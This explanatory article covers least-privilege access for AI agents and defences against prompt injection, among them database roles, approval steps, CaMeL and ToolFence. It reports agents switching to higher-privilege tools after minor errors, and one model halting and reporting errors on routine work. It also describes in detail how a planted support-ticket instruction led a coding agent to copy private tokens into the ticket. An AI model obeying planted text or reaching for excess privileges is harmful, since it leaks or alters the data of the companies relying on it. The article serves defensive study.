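Most databases let a company create roles, each with its own permissions. Suppose a company assistant reads documents and saves conversations, and staff occasionally change its system prompt. The company could create three roles:

```
GRANT SELECT ON passages, prompts TO document_reader;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON chat_log TO chat_writer;
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE ON prompts TO prompt_editor;
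```

SELECT lets a role read data, INSERT lets it add rows, and UPDATE lets it change existing rows. None of the roles can delete anything, because nobody has granted them that permission.

The assistant uses the first role to load its system prompt and find passages, and the second to save messages and reload earlier ones. Only a separate program uses the third role, to install a new prompt after a second employee has approved it.

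If an intruder gains control of one role, for instance through SQL injection, these writes remain possible:

| Role | Writes an intruder could make | Writes the database would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| document_reader | None | All |
| chat_writer | New, false messages in the chat log | Changes to existing messages, documents or prompts |
| prompt_editor | Changes to any existing prompt | Changes to messages or documents |

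False messages can still do harm when an employee resumes a conversation. An intruder could insert an answer with the wrong notice period, and the model might repeat it the next day. But each false message affects only one conversation, and the genuine messages remain in the log.

The company can narrow the second role further with a rule that lets each user read and add rows only in their own conversations. This works only if the database can reliably identify the user. If the assistant passes the user's name in a setting that the role can change, an intruder who can run SQL as that role can change it too.

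The prompt editor's password must be kept off the assistant's server. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the server gets all three roles, and separating them achieves very little. Even without that password, the intruder could send the model a different prompt without changing the stored one. Roles only limit what someone can do to the database, so the server needs its own protection.

The program that indexes new documents needs a fourth role, which can write passages. An intruder who controls that program can falsify what the assistant retrieves. Separate roles prevent a fault in one program from exposing everything, though some programs still have write access. According to CodeWall, a single login at each of BCG and Bain had write access to far more than one program needed.

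### Whether models choose the weaker tool by themselves

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable models avoid powerful tools when they don't need them, using 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and business. Each task came with six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any one of them was enough to complete it. For example, an agent asked to read a calendar might have one tool that opens only the calendar and another that can also open email and files.

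The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a task as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool while it still had a lower-privilege one left to try.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did so in 64.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

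Errors were a large part of the reason. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 of the 544 tasks. It switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in another 35. The agent at PocketOS did something similar when it hit a credential problem and looked for a more powerful way around it, though one case isn't enough to establish that the cause was the same.

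Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In one model, the training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. This makes sense because a user's request to change a record is not harmful. The agent only has to make the change in a safer way than through an administrator's tool.

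Telling models to prefer low privileges helped, but less after tools had failed. Training them for this problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models good examples, then rewarded them for finishing with weaker tools and penalised them for switching to stronger ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0 per cent, while its general test scores hardly changed. The training tasks were new but followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in a real company.

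### Whether labels change the choice

An agent can't prefer the least powerful tool without information about which one that is. In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) therefore added labels to the tools in the same 544 tasks for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* In one task, an agent has to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary HR tool carried the label "write, cost 3/10", and a tool that edits the employee database directly carried "administer, cost 8/10".

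They tested eight models, with the first call to each weaker tool always failing and a second call always succeeding. Some runs had labels, some had an instruction to follow least privilege, and some had both. As a control, they also tried labels that gave only a tool's typical response time. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large downloadable model, were:

| What the model received | Used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
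|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halve the rate in the first column of results, but the other two columns show that the model mostly tried each weaker tool once and then used a stronger one anyway. In a task to publish an article, it switched to a stronger tool after one error without labels and after three errors with them. It called the first tool again, and succeeded, only when it also had the instruction, which advised retrying.

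In a smaller test on two models, Parkinson and colleagues also replaced 30 per cent of the cost labels with random numbers, and most of the effect remained, so a company could get some benefit from imperfect labels. It would still have to keep the labels where an intruder can't edit them, or the intruder could mark the most dangerous tool as the safest.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a stronger tool too early in only 1.5 per cent of tasks, but it finished just 19.9 per cent of them. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That may be the right behaviour for a change to payroll, but it would frustrate an employee who just wants a new line manager recorded.

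Both experiments used simulated tools, and all the models tested were older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Newer models may choose better, but a company would have to test that with its own tools and realistic errors.

### Preference and enforcement

Suppose a company gives the best version of Qwen3.5-397B in that table 1,000 such tasks a day. At 2.9 per cent, it would still try to use a stronger tool too early 29 times a day. The real number would probably be lower, because tools don't usually fail on every first call. But if the assistant's account has no permission to use the stronger tool, none of those attempts would succeed.

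This difference matters more when there is an intruder. A planted instruction may override a model's preference for low privileges, but the database will still reject a command from a role that lacks permission. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, Replit's later separation of the databases doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

The model's preference still matters when a company enforces access limits. An HR assistant may need direct database access for rare repairs, and while it has that permission, only the model's choice keeps it from using the access for ordinary changes. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues describe labels as a low-effort complement to enforcement. Where possible, the company should move the repair tool to a separate assistant that only a few people can use.

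### Refusals and approvals

Narrow permissions sometimes block legitimate work. If the purchasing assistant can open only contracts from its user's department, someone covering for a colleague in another department can't use it to open that department's contracts. If that happens often, an administrator may permanently widen the assistant's access to stop the complaints.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of how agents end up with broad access. A coding assistant that summarises the open issues in one GitHub project needs two read-only tools. With one common type of token, it gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every project its user can open. A narrower token would be safer, but the assistant could not use it to repair code.

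One compromise is for the agent to ask a person whenever it needs more access, but people get used to approving. The same paper cites a vendor whose users approved 93 per cent of their coding agent's requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the users weren't necessarily careless. But someone who refuses only one request in 14 may easily stop reading them.

Requiring approval for every action also takes a lot of staff time. If 200 employees each use an assistant for 30 actions a day, and each approval takes 15 seconds, approvals take 25 hours of staff time a day. If only risky writes need approval, and they make up one action in a hundred, there are 60 requests a day, and staff could spend three minutes on each for a total of three hours.

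A useful approval request shows the exact change. An approver who sees "Change the end date of contract 4417 from 31 March to 31 May" can open the contract and check, while "Allow access to the contracts database?" gives them almost nothing to judge. The system must then make only that change, or the agent could get approval for one command and run another. For payments and permission records, the approver should be someone other than the person who gave the agent its task, because an intruder may have stolen that person's account.

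Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose to reduce the number of requests by giving an agent a small permanent set of permissions and a budget for borrowing more. Borrowed permissions expire automatically, and they use more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a dangerous combination. One such combination is reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data, and being able to change things or send information out. If an agent already has one of these three capabilities, further permissions use 1.5 times the normal amount of its budget. If it has two, they use three times the normal amount, and it can't obtain the third capability. The proposal is still untested and leaves open how well it would work in practice.

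### Permissions that combine across agents

A company can check every agent separately and still miss what they can do together. Suppose one agent can read client files and write to the company's internal wiki, while another can read the wiki and publish to the public website. Neither can publish a client file on its own, but if the first copies a client's figures into a wiki page, the second may use them in a public article.

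Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes mapping such connections. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can talk directly. In either case, their permissions must also differ enough to worry the company. An agent's real reach then includes the permissions of every agent the arrows lead to. Parisel also counts agents that approve other agents' requests. An approving agent may itself have no access to payroll, but whoever controls it can give another agent access.

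The map shows only what could happen, and in a large company it might contain more arrows than anyone can check. It would still have been useful for ServiceNow's customers. In separate research, AppOmni found that ServiceNow's platform by default put agents into teams whose members could call on one another. CyberScoop reports that in AppOmni's tests, a user with few permissions could leave text in a record that led one agent to recruit a more powerful one, which then changed data. ServiceNow said the teams were intentional, and it clarified its documentation. Customers can split agents into smaller teams by function and require a person to supervise the powerful agents.

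### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners. Under the guidance, organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

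The advice on access allows anything from separate database roles to tokens that expire. The advice on tasks is much stricter, and a consulting firm that followed it literally could hardly let an agent search client files. Many companies will probably accept the advice on access and ignore the advice on tasks.

The agencies also recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. A company can use reversibility to decide which writes need a person's approval. An agent can edit a document without approval if the company keeps the old version, and can delete a record if it stays recoverable for 48 hours and someone is likely to notice the deletion in that time. The company can't call back an email to a supplier or a cryptocurrency payment, so an approver's three minutes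 are better spent reviewing those.

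## Supabase's database connector, and input isolation

Supabase hosts databases for app developers and publishes a connector that lets an AI assistant list tables, run SQL commands and read logs in those databases. The connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside services. In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed that a stranger could use the connector to read private data by filing a support ticket.

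### How a support ticket reached a private table

General Analysis imagined a company that keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the access each party had. Customers could create tickets and add messages to them. Support staff could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. The company's developer used Cursor, a coding agent, which reached the database through a service account that could run any SQL command on any table.

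A customer filed a ticket containing a prompt injection. Support staff could read the ticket without triggering the injection. Then the developer asked Cursor for the latest tickets, and the agent followed the instruction in the customer's ticket. It opened a private table of integration tokens, which let the company's software log in to other services, and copied the contents into the ticket as a new message, where the customer could read them.

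The database worked as designed. Supabase offers row-level security, which restricts the rows each user may see, but the developer's service account was exempt. If Cursor had used the support staff's role, the database would have blocked it from reading the token table.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In a note on the demonstration, Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, calls it another case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for three conditions that together allow data theft by prompt injection:

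| Condition | In the demonstration | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The table of tokens | Use a database role that can't open the table |
| Untrusted text | The customer's ticket | Let only a model without tools read tickets |
| A way to send data out | Write access to the ticket's messages | Make the connection read-only |

Users often create this combination by accident when they connect several tools, such as one that reads private files and another that sends email. Supabase's connector supplied all three parts by itself. The agent moved the data from a table the customer couldn't read to one the customer could, without the data ever leaving the database.

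With read-only access, the agent might still have read the tokens and shown them to the developer, but it could not have sent them to the customer that way. Willison still sees an enormous risk in a read-only connection. The agent may have another way to send data out, such as a tool that requests web pages, or the developer may paste its answer into a reply to the customer without reading it closely.

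Tampering requires less than theft does. An agent that reads untrusted text and has write access can follow an instruction in that text to change an invoice, even if it holds no secrets and can't contact anyone outside. General Analysis did not demonstrate tampering, but the service account had the necessary write access.

### Supabase's response

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, but says that no customer had reported such a leak. Supabase objects to the claim that the connector "bypasses" row-level security, because the rules stay in force and the connector may be using an account with higher privileges. That is technically correct, but the distinction doesn't help a company whose tokens appear in a ticket.

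Supabase had wrapped query results in a warning telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and tested this on less capable models, which are easier to fool. It also experimented with models that look for dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but "did not eliminate it".

The post's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. Its author admits to first wanting to argue about General Analysis's set-up, but then accepted that many people who build apps with AI work directly on their live database. Replit's customers had also worked this way until that July.

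Supabase now hosts the connector itself and recommends a read-only mode, which runs SQL as a database user that can't write and switches off the other tools that make changes. This is a much stronger safeguard than a warning to the model, but the user has to choose it. The basic address in the set-up instructions doesn't include the read-only option or the option that limits the connector to a single project. Without that limit, an agent can reach every project in the organisation's account.

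### Why a language model has no placeholder

Parameterised queries would not have helped General Analysis's imaginary company. They keep a user's text from accidentally becoming part of a command, but here the ticket influenced which commands Cursor itself wrote, and those commands were valid.

A developer can try to apply the same idea one step earlier, by storing the user's request and the ticket separately and labelling the ticket as data. But the two have to be combined into one text before the model can use them, and the label becomes part of that text. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says labels, detectors and special training all try to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

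The distinction is also less clear in ordinary language than in SQL, because some outside instructions are legitimate. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a website that emails a one-time code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page. An agent has to follow those instructions to log in.

Training can make a model much better at telling these cases apart, but the result is a probability. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it with the hardware protection that stops a computer from running data as a program. That protection works every time, and nobody would rely on a version that worked 99 per cent of the time. Suppose a model resists 99 per cent of planted instructions and an attacker files 100 tickets. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

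1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A real attacker would probably do better by learning from each failure. David C therefore recommends recording failed tool calls, which may reveal someone refining an attack.

David C also suggests planning for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. On that assumption, the company in the demonstration had given anyone who could file a ticket an account that could run any SQL command. If an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after limiting the tools, he thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

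He notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection. CodeWall still reported SQL injection flaws at both McKinsey and Bain in 2026.

### Marking, filtering and a reader without tools

The simplest form of input isolation is marking. The application puts untrusted text between tags, or encodes it so it looks different from the rest. It can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Marking takes little effort and can be used with any model, but the model still has to treat the marked text as untrusted.

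Filtering removes suspicious passages before the agent sees them. A strict filter can also remove useful text, such as a customer's report that "your help page told me to delete my key". When *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one filter with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. *AutoDojo* also found that filters do worse against attackers who adapt their wording to get past them.

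Marking and filtering both still let the model that reads untrusted text use the tools. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. One reads untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't carry out a planted instruction to delete a table. The other has tools but never sees that text.

The two models still have to work together without passing the attacker's instruction along. If the first model summarises a ticket and the second model reads the summary, the instruction may survive in it. The software around the models can instead store the summary under a name such as "summary 1". The second model can then use that name to have the software show the summary to the developer, without seeing the text itself.

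Limiting the reader to a narrow set of answers is safer still. If it can return only a number from 1 to 5 for how urgent a ticket is, an attacker might get a trivial ticket marked as a 5 but couldn't use the answer to pass on an instruction.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the two models with a fixed plan and checks on the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works and give a short plan that is easy to follow. A user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the general channel of a chat service and tell him that the meeting is at three. In simplified form, the plan is:

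```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The first model, the planner, writes these lines from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It hasn't seen the messages in the channel, so they couldn't have influenced the plan.

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the plan line by line. It fetches the messages and stores them under the name "messages", with a tag recording their source. The planner doesn't receive them.

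For the second line, the interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined reader, a model without tools that has to return an email address. Someone may have planted an instruction in the channel to send the company's client list to a stranger. Even if the reader follows that instruction, it can't add a line to the plan or open the client list. It can at most return the stranger's address instead of Bob's.

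The data-flow checks deal with that remaining problem. Each value has a tag that records its sources and who may read it, and the tag stays with the value throughout the plan. The text "Meeting at 3pm" is trusted because it came from the user, while the address remains untrusted because it came from the channel. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example.

Before sending the message, the interpreter runs the company's policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the call. If the policy accepts recipients only from the user's own request or the staff directory, the interpreter blocks any message to the stranger.

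It would also block the message if the reader had returned Bob's correct address, because the policy checks where the address came from, not whether it is right. For the message to go through, the planner would have to look Bob up in the directory. A looser policy would let the original plan work, but the stranger might then learn the meeting time.

A policy can also check the list of who may read a value. If the plan sends a salary file to Bob, the policy can require that Bob be on the file's list.

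CaMeL would stop the attack on the Supabase connector. If the developer asked for the latest tickets, the planner would write one query for the ticket table and a line to display the result, and text in a ticket could not add a query for the tokens. If the developer instead asked the agent to "read the newest ticket and fix whatever is wrong", the planner would have to write a plan without knowing what was wrong.

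Open-ended requests are also riskier for ordinary agents. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests, adapted attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, compared with 13.9 per cent when the user specified the task fully.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

A company may protect each of its agents with CaMeL and still be vulnerable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents: one to query a database, one to send notifications, and one to coordinate them. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the information to an outsider.

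The database agent and the coordinator handled the data first, and both followed their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planner read the planted text and added an email to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with two channels between agents. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. The other carries the data, which the receiving planner can refer to by name but can't read. They call this version multi-CaMeL.

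### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested most of these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and 35 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 test cases. A good defence lets the agent complete the ordinary tasks while few or no attacks succeed.

In the original 2025 tests, CaMeL was much more secure than marking, repeating the user's request, or limiting the agent's tools, and cost comparatively little in completed tasks, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues. Later comparisons have been less flattering about the tasks. Li and colleagues obtained these results in 2026 with the model Qwen3-max:

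| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 64.2% | 9.6% |
| Marking untrusted text | 70.1% | 11.2% |
| PromptArmor, a filter | 63.2% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% |

ToolFence is Li and colleagues' own system. Before the agent sees any untrusted text, a separate model turns the user's request into exact permissions, such as one payment of $100 to a named company. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against those permissions. It would reject a $100 payment to anyone else, and a second payment to the named company.

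When the agent needs a step that the permissions don't cover, another model decides whether to allow it. This helps ToolFence complete more tasks than CaMeL, but security again depends partly on a model's judgement. ToolFence was also faster on the tasks that Li and colleagues timed, taking 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even lower score for CaMeL, 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for its own system. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Researchers with rival designs made both comparisons, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run it. But a large loss of completed tasks is plausible for a system that has to plan before it reads. *SPA* (2026), which also plans first, let through four of the 949 attacks without data-flow checks and none with them, while the share of ordinary tasks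 completed fell from 53 to 29 per cent.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion for those two by less than one further point. Most failures happened because the agent discovered it needed an extra step only after it had read something. One of CaMeL's inventors, Ilia Shumailov, worked on this study, so it may be biased toward CaMeL, while the rivals' comparisons may be biased against it.

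They also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Almost all of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against the weaker models. Without any defence, GPT-4.1 followed 36.1 per cent of the planted instructions, while GPT-5.5 followed none of the 949 and completed 86.6 per cent of the ordinary tasks.

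An unprotected GPT-5.5 therefore scores better than any defence in the table. This is stronger evidence of AgentDojo's limits than of GPT-5.5's security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and point to a large public contest in which every leading model tested followed some planted instructions. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out for this reason. On another benchmark, AgentThreatBench, its system stopped all 720 attacks and completed 64 to 77 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and settings.

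*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) makes the strongest security claim on AgentDojo itself, reporting that no attack succeeded even when the attacker adapted to the defence. But that test gave the system an ideal policy for every task. A company would have to write or generate its own policies, and some would contain mistakes.

Attack success rates also rise above zero on harder tests. On AgentLAB, where an attack unfolds over many ordinary-looking steps, 29.4 per cent of attacks on Qwen3-max got past ToolFence and 35.2 per cent got past CaMeL, compared with 76.3 per cent that succeeded without a defence. ToolFence has the best combination of security and completed tasks in Li and colleagues' comparison, but a company that relied on it alone would still take a considerable risk.

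*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it, and the evidence supports this. A more resistant model still helps, because the model has to make some of the decisions.

### What gets past isolation

Untrusted text can still affect which part of a fixed plan the agent carries out. Suppose a plan refunds a customer if the ticket describes a damaged parcel and otherwise closes the ticket. A customer who lies about the parcel gets the refund without any prompt injection, and the agent has handled the ticket as the company intended. The company needs evidence of the damage or a limit on refunds.

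A false fact in a trusted record is harder to deal with, because isolation can limit what a record makes an agent do but can't check whether the record is true. CaMeL would correctly tag the altered Warsaw salary from the BCG example as coming from the warehouse, and the policy would allow the answer because the company trusts its own data.

Labels can also be wrong. A company might mark its whole database as trusted because only its own software writes to it, forgetting that one table contains text from customers. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's interpreter can also leave a value marked as trusted because it misses that the value depends on an untrusted condition.

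None of this stops an intruder who reaches the database directly. BCG's open endpoint ran SQL for anyone who sent it, without passing it through a model first. Input isolation also doesn't protect a program that opens uploaded files, so Hugging Face's preview workers needed separate isolation.

An intruder with direct write access can get around input isolation. CaMeL assumes the system prompt is trustworthy, so its planner follows it. If the prompt is in a database the intruder can edit, as CodeWall says Lilli's were, the intruder can change the plans without hiding an instruction in a document. CaMeL's policies could still block some of the resulting tool calls, if the company stores the policies where the intruder can't edit them.
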